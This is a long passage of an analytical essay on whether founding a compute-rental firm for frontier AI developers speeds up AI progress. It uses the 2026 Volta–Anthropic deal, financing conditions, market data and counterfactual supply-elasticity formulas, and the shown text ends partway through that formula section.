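# The ethics of founding companies that supply compute to AI developers

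## What compute-rental firms do and why founding one raises a moral question

A compute-rental firm buys or leases the specialised chips that AI systems run on, installs them in data centres, and rents out the computing power, or compute. The trade press calls the newer firms neoclouds to distinguish them from hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Both sell to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models of their time.

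The ethics of founding such a firm matters most to people who could start one and worry about where AI is heading. Compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so a founder who adds to the supply may help dangerous systems arrive sooner. But the founder may also change almost nothing, because a rival would have rented the same building and installed the same chips. Little published work addresses this decision directly, though philosophers have written a great deal about accomplices and about people who do harm that someone else would have done anyway, and AI-safety writers have argued for years over whether to take jobs at frontier developers. Those arguments apply only in part to a founder, and how far they apply depends on how the business works.

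### What a developer rents, and why it rents

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to produce a model, adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on the training data. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Developers also run many experiments, which usually count with training as research and development. The split between research and inference varies by developer. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a dataset from a research institute that tracks AI trends. Anthropic spent far more on research than on inference. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports figures from the company's share-sale prospectus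 of $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion for serving customers.

Developers usually rent a whole cluster rather than individual chips. A cluster consists of racks of chips on a fast internal network, housed in a building with enough electricity and cooling, plus the software and staff that keep it running. People in the industry measure this capacity in chips, chip-hours or megawatts.

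AI developers growing this fast would find it hard to own all their compute. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab can use their parent companies' data centres, but a stand-alone developer would have to find land, grid connections and tens of billions of dollars years before the income arrived. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave the company unable to pay, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Renting shifts only some of this risk to suppliers, because they want long commitments in return.

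Anthropic also has reason to look beyond the hyperscalers. Its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it and could put their own AI products first when capacity runs short. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company acknowledged this risk in its prospectus. Anthropic's remedy is a programme called Anthropic Direct, which amounts to setting up its own data centres, though even that involves renting. Partners find the sites and the power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the capacity from them for $125.2 billion over five years.

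### Kinds of compute-rental firm

Most compute-rental firms own or lease clusters and sell time on them. Many started in cryptocurrency. When that market cooled, CoreWeave, now the best known, switched its chips to AI, and more miners followed during the chip shortage after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, according to Futuriom's *AI, GPU Clouds, and Neoclouds in the Age of Inference* (2025). These firms differ a lot in what they own. *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai, describes a range from a company that builds power plants to one that has only chips and contracts.

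A marketplace such as SF Compute matches people who have spare chips with people who want a cluster for a short time. It adds usable compute mostly by filling hours when chips would otherwise sit idle, so it can operate without building anything.

Some owners use their clusters for charitable purposes. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, has given safety researchers free time on its machines, and Voltage Park began in 2023 as a cloud company under charitable ownership. Such owners can accept a lower return than a commercial firm, but they draw on the same limited supply of chips and power.

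The harder moral case is an ordinary commercial firm whose main customer is a frontier developer. Volta is a good example, partly because it is so new that its founders' role is still easy to see.

### The Volta deal, step by step

Ricard Boada and Sofia Gumuzio, former executives in the infrastructure business of the asset manager Brookfield, founded Volta Infra Holdings in early 2026. By August the company had a $10 billion contract.

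The site belongs to Bitdeer, a bitcoin miner. On 29 June 2026 Bitdeer (2026) announced that it had signed a lease for its campus at Tydal, in Norway, with an unnamed tenant. The lease was not yet in force, partly because the tenant still had to complete its arrangements with a customer and with suppliers. Those arrangements were in place by 4 August, when Bitdeer (2026) named a Volta subsidiary as the tenant and put the lease at 16 years and about $4.7 billion. The campus is to deliver 121 megawatts to the computers, or about 133 with cooling and other overheads. Half is due at the end of 2026 and the rest at the end of March 2027. Bitdeer keeps ownership of the campus and still has to spend about $500 million to finish it. The campus uses local hydropower, and Volta reimburses Bitdeer for the power it uses.

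Nvidia supplies the Vera Rubin chips, and Dell is the technology provider. Nvidia also joined a $300 million funding round that valued Volta at $2.4 billion. The Decoder pointed out this overlap between supplier and backer in *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*. The round pays for only a small part of what Volta has to build. Volta plans to get more money from a $5 billion programme with the Spanish asset manager Azora and from bank loans. JPMorgan affiliates and another bank are expected to arrange letters of credit worth about $1.3 billion, which are promises to pay Bitdeer if Volta does not.

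Volta has described its customer only as an AI lab. People who spoke to Bloomberg named the customer as Anthropic and said the term was six years. Neither company had publicly confirmed the name in early August, according to WowTale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026), though later press coverage treats it as settled. The Norwegian technology site Digi.no reports in *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) that the customer will sell AI services to Europe, which suggests the compute is for inference more than training.

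Ten billion dollars over six years is roughly $1.67 billion a year, and Bitdeer's rent averages about $0.29 billion a year. That leaves nearly $1.4 billion a year for chips, electricity, interest, staff and profit, so the building accounts for a small share of the contract's value. This estimate assumes that the whole contract runs at Tydal, which may be wrong, because The Next Web's *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* described only part of the capacity as coming through Bitdeer.

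Boada and Gumuzio supply none of the physical inputs. *Investing in Volta* (Raghuram and Xu, 2026) says they brought contacts in land and power, experience in financing data centres, and a cloud-software team that Volta acquired from an older provider, Genesis Cloud. Raghuram and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that co-led the funding round, so their praise is weak evidence, but Bitdeer's June announcement supports them on the main point. The campus and its landlord were already there, but the lease had no force until the tenant lined up a customer and suppliers. The founders' contribution was to get all the parties to commit at once.

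### Why lenders steer new firms towards frontier developers

The customer's long-term promise to pay for capacity brings in revenue, and lenders also accept it as security for loans to build that capacity. Bankers call this promise an offtake contract, a term from mining and energy.

A large data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and the chips inside lose value quickly. A company less than a year old has no track record for a bank to judge, but the bank can look at who has promised to pay the company, for how many years, and how likely that customer is to run out of money. Raghuram and Xu write that debt pays for most data-centre construction and that lenders want a creditworthy customer committed for five years.

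Evan Conrad, who runs SF Compute, said in a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *SF Compute*, that buyers of AI compute care about price above almost everything else. An ordinary web company buys only as many processors as it needs, but a company that trains models can always use more, so it tries to get as many as possible for its budget. A 10% saving on a billion dollars of hardware is worth $100 million, and software that is pleasant to use can't make up for that. Rental firms therefore compete on cost, and much of their cost is interest. Conrad says a firm is in the best position when it has a long contract with a customer who will not default. Short contracts at low prices are the worst, because the firm pays the highest interest on the least certain income.

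Suppose a firm borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal yearly instalments over five years. It would pay about $250 million a year at 8% interest and about $291 million at 14% (both rates are illustrative). A firm paying the higher rate needs about a sixth more income to cover its repayments, but if it raised its prices, the customers Conrad describes would leave for a cheaper competitor. CoreWeave's net interest expense was $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 23% of its revenue, based on figures in EconoTimes's *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

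Few customers besides hyperscalers and the biggest frontier developers can offer the reliable long-term contracts that banks want. Most start-ups raise money for about 18 months at a time, as Raghuram and Xu point out, so a five-year promise from one of them is worth little to a lender. Volta's investors present it as the neocloud for small technology companies and say its financing method will make long contracts available to them, but its first big customer is, by all reports, Anthropic. A founder who wants to serve universities or safety researchers instead has to pay more to borrow, if a bank will lend at all.

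Frontier developers are risky customers too. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments falling due in the 12 months after September 2026, and its revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion. It can pay if it keeps growing fast. Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*, points out a further risk for Volta: its customer's contract lasts six years, but Volta cannot leave the Tydal lease for ten. At the average rent, the four years after the contract ends would cost about $1.2 billion. Volta will then have a strong reason to sign the same developer or a similar one, whatever its founders think about AI risk by that time.

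### How big the market is

Anthropic's filings show demand unusually clearly. Its amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of it for computing and running to 2045. Forlini had put the total at $542–567 billion using the version published two weeks earlier, so the number depends heavily on the date and on what one counts. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Volta contract is about 1% of the $900.9 billion.

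CoreWeave, a compute supplier, had third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier. Its backlog, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, was about $132.5 billion, roughly ten times the revenue it expects for 2026. Three months earlier, the backlog was $104 billion, and chief executive Michael Intrator described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

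Rental firms are still small next to the hyperscalers. The newsletter measuredai puts the revenue of all neoclouds at about $12 billion a quarter in mid-2026. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion* puts second-quarter revenue for the whole cloud market, which includes a lot of ordinary computing, at $143 billion. Amazon had 28% of that, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%. If the two counts are comparable, neoclouds had about 8%.

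Ownership of AI chips, a more relevant measure here, is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter and Chinese companies just over 5%. Epoch AI gives no separate figure for rental firms, which share the remaining 24% or so with every other owner, including SpaceX and a large group that the institute could not break down. Rental firms probably play a somewhat larger role than ownership suggests, because some hyperscalers are also their customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own clients.

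### The moral question

At its simplest, the question is whether it is wrong to sell frontier developers something that helps them build systems you think are dangerous, when others are ready to sell it to them.

Much of the worry is about timing. In AI, "timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing most human jobs. A speed-up is the number of days earlier that AI reaches a given level because of some act. People disagree about whether a speed-up is bad. Those who want frontier AI to arrive later mostly argue that methods for controlling it and laws to govern it lag behind the systems, and that more time would let the methods and laws catch up. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that called on developers to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. In November 2026 a group of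 California non-profits asked a court to stop five groups of developers from developing or deploying more capable systems, as EconoTimes reported.

Those who want frontier AI sooner point to the diseases it might help cure, and some fear that a rival country will develop it first. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm behind Volta, wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down would cost lives. Someone who agrees with him has little reason to worry that founding a compute-rental firm would speed AI up. Founders face the dilemma if they would prefer frontier AI to come later, or are unsure.

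For them, much depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if they had not started the company. At Tydal, Volta supplies 121 megawatts over a six-year contract, or 726 megawatt-years. If another tenant would otherwise have filled the same halls with the same chips six months later, Volta's net addition is 121 megawatts for half a year, or about 60 megawatt-years. If no other tenant would have come and the chips would have sat in a warehouse, the net addition is the full 726. The founders do the same thing in both cases, but their effect is twelve times larger in the second. Even the larger addition affects timelines only if rented compute makes frontier models arrive sooner.

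## Does rented compute advance frontier AI?

Compute advances frontier AI when it helps the best models reach a new level of capability sooner. Much AI computing doesn't do this, such as ranking Instagram posts, generating pictures and running models that anyone can download. Someone worried about AI timelines therefore needs to know how much of a rental firm's capacity advances the frontier.

The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone accounted for 10–15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, so new capacity is more likely than existing capacity to go to frontier developers. In an illustrative Epoch AI scenario, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI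 compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They would then take 30% of the compute added in the first year and use about 80% of all AI compute within five years.

### Four routes from a rack to a better model

Rented compute advances frontier AI most directly by allowing larger training runs. More computation allows a bigger model, more training data or both, and the compute used to train notable models has grown an estimated four- to fivefold a year since 2010 (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A site like Volta's in Norway is big enough to matter. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to electricity, its 121 megawatts would run the equivalent of roughly 110,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a standard unit. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100s could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's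 at once, so Volta's site could handle at least two or three. GPT-4 came out in 2023, though, and today's largest runs need far more compute.

Developers also use compute for experiments. Before committing to an expensive run, they try ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. With more chips, a research team can test more ideas and test them closer to full scale.

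Compute that serves users advances frontier AI more slowly, by earning money. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent about $2.7 billion on inference. That left $1.8 billion towards the $4.1 billion it spent on compute for research and training, and investors had to cover most of the difference. Revenue then grew to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same months. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, estimates that switching on Anthropic's planned data centres early would gain the company $1.3 billion a month.

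The newest way compute can advance frontier AI is by running models that do AI research. Models already write much of the code for experiments, which also need chips to run. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that using AI to improve AI is the core of its business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

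Cunningham and colleagues examined whether this loop could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling the efficiency of training methods adds about seven points. If each point makes AI research 15% more productive, seven points nearly triple research effort, which is roughly the increase it has taken in the past to triple efficiency again. The loop would therefore start to sustain itself at about 15% per point.

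Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual return at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold boost from using Claude over a period in which its models gained 16 points, and a 9% gain compounded 16 times is about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers overestimated the boost but that the return per point is rising. A loop below the threshold still speeds up research, but it needs outside inputs, mainly chips, to keep going.

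### How developers divide their compute

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a minority of what developers spend on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose share-sale documents disclosed their spending on research compute. For each released model, the paper estimates the computation used in the final run, then converts it to dollars using a range of chip prices and assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran. The table combines these results with Epoch AI's figures for inference.

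| Developer and period | Compute for research and training | Share of it in final training runs | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown | about $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | not estimated |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | not estimated |

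These percentages are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model whose cost is very uncertain, and without that model family MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap in computation is probably smaller.

Even so, knowing that a customer will train its flagship model elsewhere should give a founder little reassurance. About nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to other work, much of which could fit in a mid-sized data centre. Experimental results also spread, so compute that helps the leading developer is likely to help its followers soon afterwards. Denain and Wu point out that a developer behind the frontier can learn what worked from publications, rumours or the leading models' output, and avoid much of the cost. According to Epoch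 AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026.

### How much of the progress is really due to compute?

A better training method can produce an equally good model with fewer chips, so compute might account for less of AI's progress than it seems to. Early attempts to measure this treated algorithms as a separate source of progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, took 44 times less computation by 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a gain for language models of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Raw compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for about 60% of the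 progress and algorithms for 40%. Ho and colleagues considered whether new methods help more at larger scale, but the effect looked negligible in their data and they left it out of their main model.

Rented compute's contribution to frontier AI no longer looks negligible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models instead of fitting curves to published results. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, and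 the gap widened with scale.

The switch to transformers yields an estimated 352-fold efficiency gain when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which also helps more at larger scale, adds another 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer with a small budget would have seen less than a hundredfold improvement from all the algorithmic progress of the period.

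If this is right, the 60–40 split understates compute's contribution, because most of the algorithmic gains would have helped little without the chips to exploit them. It would also be hard to recognise a valuable new method without a large cluster to test it on. But this conclusion relies on extrapolating from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thousands of times fewer than frontier models have.

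Progress also depends on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years and trained the combinations at small scale. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. This is only limited evidence that a founder who supplies chips contributes less to progress. Patel and Han think the main value of design work was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, and that careful data selection may matter less for big models. Developers also use compute to filter and generate data.

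Much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, but none of these experiments covers it. Estimates of how fast training methods improve overall range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that different assumptions can change some of them by nearly a factor of ten. I don't think any exact split between compute and algorithms is currently defensible, but the newer evidence suggests that the two are harder to separate than people thought, which makes compute more important.

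### What slower growth in compute would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what happens if developers get less compute than they are used to. It uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

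In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and those methods improve at a rate that depends on how much compute goes into experiments. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates over those years, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon. If a developer's compute tripled each year instead of quadrupling, the growth rate of its compute would fall by about a fifth on a logarithmic scale, and the time horizon would double about every nine months instead of every seven.

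Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which training methods stay nearly the same while compute varies. Within each family, time horizons grew with compute nearly as predicted, though they levelled off somewhat at the top. The researchers then applied OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI first completes month-long software tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because systems reach that standard later and so more of the progress towards it happens during the slow period.

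Those dates are probably too late. In the model, only compute limits the improvement of training methods, so AI researchers working on existing chips cannot cause a surge in progress. OpenAI's hundredfold shift towards coding models suggests that such a surge deserves more weight than it did in 2025. The forecast is more useful for showing that less compute means slower progress on both fronts, as long as new methods depend on experiments. But it describes a developer's total compute, and one rental firm supplies a small part of that. By Parekh's account, Anthropic expected to have about 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so the Tydal campus would add between 2% and 3%.

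### Which customers are closest to the frontier?

Rented compute advances frontier AI most directly when a frontier developer uses it for research, since training runs and experiments feed into the developer's next model. The link may be weaker if the developer uses the cluster to serve customers, as Volta's apparently will, but how much weaker depends on what the developer does with its other chips.

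Suppose a developer splits 1,000 megawatts evenly between research and serving users, then rents another 100 megawatts and uses them only for inference. If it already meets all its users' demand, it can move 100 megawatts of inference to the new site and use the freed capacity for research. The founder has then expanded research by 100 megawatts without hosting any of it. If users want more than the developer can supply, the new site may go entirely to them, and research benefits only later, through revenue. If the developer keeps its even split, research would gain 50 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend comparable amounts on both because they can trade one off against the other, which is a reason to expect a roughly even split.

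Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, and the developer may be unable to use those chips for research, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes. A contract that limits a site to inference would therefore restrict the developer's total research only if the developer couldn't shift work between sites.

Start-ups that fine-tune open models are much further from the frontier. They train an existing model a little more for a particular job, such as reading contracts, and the models they start from are already months behind the best. These start-ups could still free up compute for a frontier developer by leaving another provider. Suppose a new firm rents 100 megawatts to start-ups, and 60 of those would otherwise have come from older rental firms. If frontier developers take 30% of the 60 megawatts those firms now have to sell,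 as in Epoch AI's illustration of growth, they gain 18 megawatts, and they might take more in a tight market. Start-ups that couldn't have rented anywhere else don't free up any compute.

Chips can also go to different customers from the ones a founder first chose. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models, then agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A firm that starts by serving small companies will face similar offers when its contracts end.

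There is little direct evidence about university laboratories. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small clusters are poorly suited to discovering methods that help only at scale. Universities sometimes discover such methods anyway. FlashAttention, which Patel and Han list among the innovations that made larger training runs practical, came out of Stanford in 2022. Academics also publish, so frontier developers can use their ideas. Renting 100 megawatts to a university would probably advance frontier AI much less than renting it to Anthropic, with a small chance of it helping a great deal.

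### Is compute really what holds developers back?

Sceptics argue that extra chips no longer produce much progress. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which seems to support his view. Others think developers will run out of good data before they run out of chips.

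The GPT-5 example is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* covers only the final training run. Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's research compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An age of research would also need chips for experiments. After a search for the strongest obstacles, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow progress without stopping it.

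Developers behave as if they were short of compute. Anthropic plans to expand from 1.4 gigawatts of compute in 2025 to more than 15 in 2028, and OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026. In a November survey reported by the analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days.

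Most of this shows a shortage of compute for serving users rather than for research. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush to unexpected demand for Anthropic's coding and office products. A sceptic can accept all of it and still hold that a lack of better ideas limits the next model. Developers could also be wrong about what they need. Kahn points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its cloud commitments are fixed.

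Developers' research spending is better evidence. According to Epoch AI, about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to inference. The company presumably thought the research was worth more to it than anything else the money could have bought. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics, that if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the budget indicates how much output responds to that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If nearly all the rest is compute, 10% more compute would raise research effort by 6% or 7%.

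That estimate relies on developers judging their own needs correctly, and it is little guide to the effects of very large changes. Nobody knows how well extra researchers, human or artificial, can substitute for chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this from past changes in wages and chip prices was inconclusive. If researchers are good substitutes, a developer that lost a supplier could make up much of the difference with cleverer experiments. If they are poor substitutes, the growing supply of artificial researchers will make each additional rack more valuable, because each researcher will need chips to test its ideas.

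## Would a rival have built the same capacity?

A founder can speed up AI only by adding computing power that would not have existed, or would have come later, without the new firm. This net addition may be much smaller than the capacity the firm announces, because a new data centre can take its chips, electricity or customers from another one.

How much a founder adds to total capacity depends mostly on which input is scarce. Suppose the industry has enough chips for eight data centres but only seven buildings with the power to run them. A founder who finds an eighth building can use the idle chips, so all of its capacity is new. Now suppose there are eight buildings but only enough chips for seven. A founder who opens a ninth can fill it only by outbidding another buyer, whose building then stays empty, so total capacity does not change.

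### Which inputs are scarce?

Money looks plentiful, at least for projects with a strong guarantor. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic paid for the data centres it announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors committed nearly $50 billion in loans, about $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips (TPUs) and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit frontier developers in the near term.

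But those lenders relied on the credit of larger companies. Broadcom, which supplies the chips with Google, promised to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest protected portion and 8.5% on the unprotected portion. The promise explains only part of that gap, because the protected lenders are also repaid first. Google similarly backed the rent on the buildings. Volta had no such parent or partner and used bank letters of credit instead, which Forkast describes as shifting the risk from the start-up to established institutions.

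Investors grew more nervous in the autumn of 2026. In October, after a week of worry about young cloud providers' debts, The Information asked how many of these companies the market and Nvidia could support (*Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*). On 2 November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that if suppliers lose their outside financing, the capacity they have promised may come late, cost more or never arrive (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Financing may now be the hardest thing for a new rental firm without a guarantor to find.

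It is difficult to judge whether a rival would have supplied the same chips. Each chip needs a processor from an advanced factory, stacks of fast memory, and a packaging step that joins the two, and a shortage of any of these delays the finished chip. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Romeo Dean, a forecaster, argued in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) that chipmakers could afford to expand a great deal. Nvidia's 2025 earnings would have covered three years of capital spending at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its processors. But factories take years to build, so output can't rise much within a year, however high prices go. The 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 is consistent with this, although a shortage of powered buildings would also have raised those prices.

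Patel and Dean estimate that connecting a large new source of electricity to the American grid takes more than five years, compared with about two years to build a gigawatt data centre. Developers can partly avoid the queue by burning gas on site, and they can also agree to cut their use at peak times. A Duke University study they cite found that the grid could free up 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their use for about 22 hours a year. Electricity generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so builders can pay a lot extra to get it sooner. Patel and Dean conclude that people underrate how far supply can respond to high prices, though they thought skilled labour might run short first. One 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas had more than 5,000 workers.

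How Anthropic buys compute suggests that it worries more about buildings than chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company reserves data-centre space early and commits to the chips later. It arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it, while some of its power contracts run for 20 years. Global Data Center Hub judges that power is the tightest constraint. Another possible explanation is that a developer who waits to order chips can choose from newer models. But Epoch AI also singles out sites, noting that one with a large power connection, permits and equipment on order is worth far more than an empty field. Three of the companies behind Anthropic's five sites, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, came from bitcoin mining and already had such connections, as Bitdeer did in Norway.

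At the end of 2026, sites with power look like the scarcest input for anyone planning years ahead, though chips are probably just as scarce for anyone who wants them within months.

### Two formulas

A simple model shows how much a founder's capacity adds to the total supply once everyone else has reacted to it. When the price rises by 1%, suppliers raise output by *s*% (the supply elasticity) and buyers cut purchases by *d*% (the demand elasticity).

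Take first a founder who brings capacity that nobody else could have brought, equal to 1% of the market. The price of compute falls by some percentage, *p*. Rivals respond by building *s* × *p* per cent less, and developers respond by renting *d* × *p* per cent more. The market balances when these two responses together absorb the founder's 1%, so *p* equals 1/(*s* + *d*). Only the increase in what developers rent is new, which gives:

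net share = *d*/(*s* + *d*)

If both elasticities are 1, the net share is one half, so rivals build one megawatt less for every two the founder adds. Volta's 121 megawatts would then raise total capacity by about 60.

Now take a founder who brings nothing scarce and simply bids for chips. The founder's order equals 1% of the chip market and pushes the price up by *p* per cent. Manufacturers make *s* × *p* per cent more chips, and other buyers take *d* × *p* per cent fewer. Only the extra production is new:

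net share = *s*/(*s* + *d*)

If manufacturers can barely respond (*s* = 0.1) and *d* = 1, the net share is about 9%. Volta would add 11 megawatts, and the chips for the other 110 would have run elsewhere.

Responsive suppliers shrink the effect of a founder who brings something new, because they are the rivals who would have filled the gap. They enlarge the effect of a founder who only places an order, because they are the manufacturers who turn that order into more chips. Over a few months *s* might be 0.1, so the net share would be 91% for the first founder and 9% for the second. Over several years *s* might reach 1, and both shares would be one half.

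A demand elasticity of 1 is reasonable for developers who behave as Conrad describes, because a company that spends a fixed budget on as many chips as possible will buy about 1% more when the price falls by 1%. The supply figures are only illustrations. When the market is sold out, *d* may be well above 1, since developers would take much more capacity at the current price if it were available. Under the formulas, a high *d* means that a founder with a truly new source of capacity adds nearly all of it to the total, while one who bids for scarce chips adds almost nothing.

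The second formula may still overstate the effect of a founder like Volta's, because it assumes that the founder's order comes on top of everyone else's. If the developer would otherwise have given the same contract to another supplier, that supplier would have ordered the same chips, and total demand for them would not have changed.

### Founders who bring a site and buy the chips

Most founders fit neither formula exactly, because they find a site, which may be scarce, and then buy chips in the same market as everyone else. The model also covers this case if every data centre needs a fixed amount of each input.

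Define the tightness of an input as its share of a data centre's cost divided by its supply elasticity. An input is tight if it is expensive and suppliers can't easily produce more. Suppose the founder's site adds 1% to the world's usable sites and total capacity ends up growing by *n* per cent. Chip prices rise, because the industry needs *n* per cent more chips, and site rents fall, because other landlords supply 1 − *n* per cent less. With *d* at 1, developers will rent the additional capacity only if the overall cost of compute falls by *n* per cent. Working this through gives:

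net share = site tightness/(1 + site tightness + chip tightness)

The cost shares can come from Nscale, a London rental firm developing a campus in West Virginia. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that planning documents put the cost of the full campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. Chips are therefore about two-thirds of the cost, and everything else is one-third. The elasticities below are illustrative.

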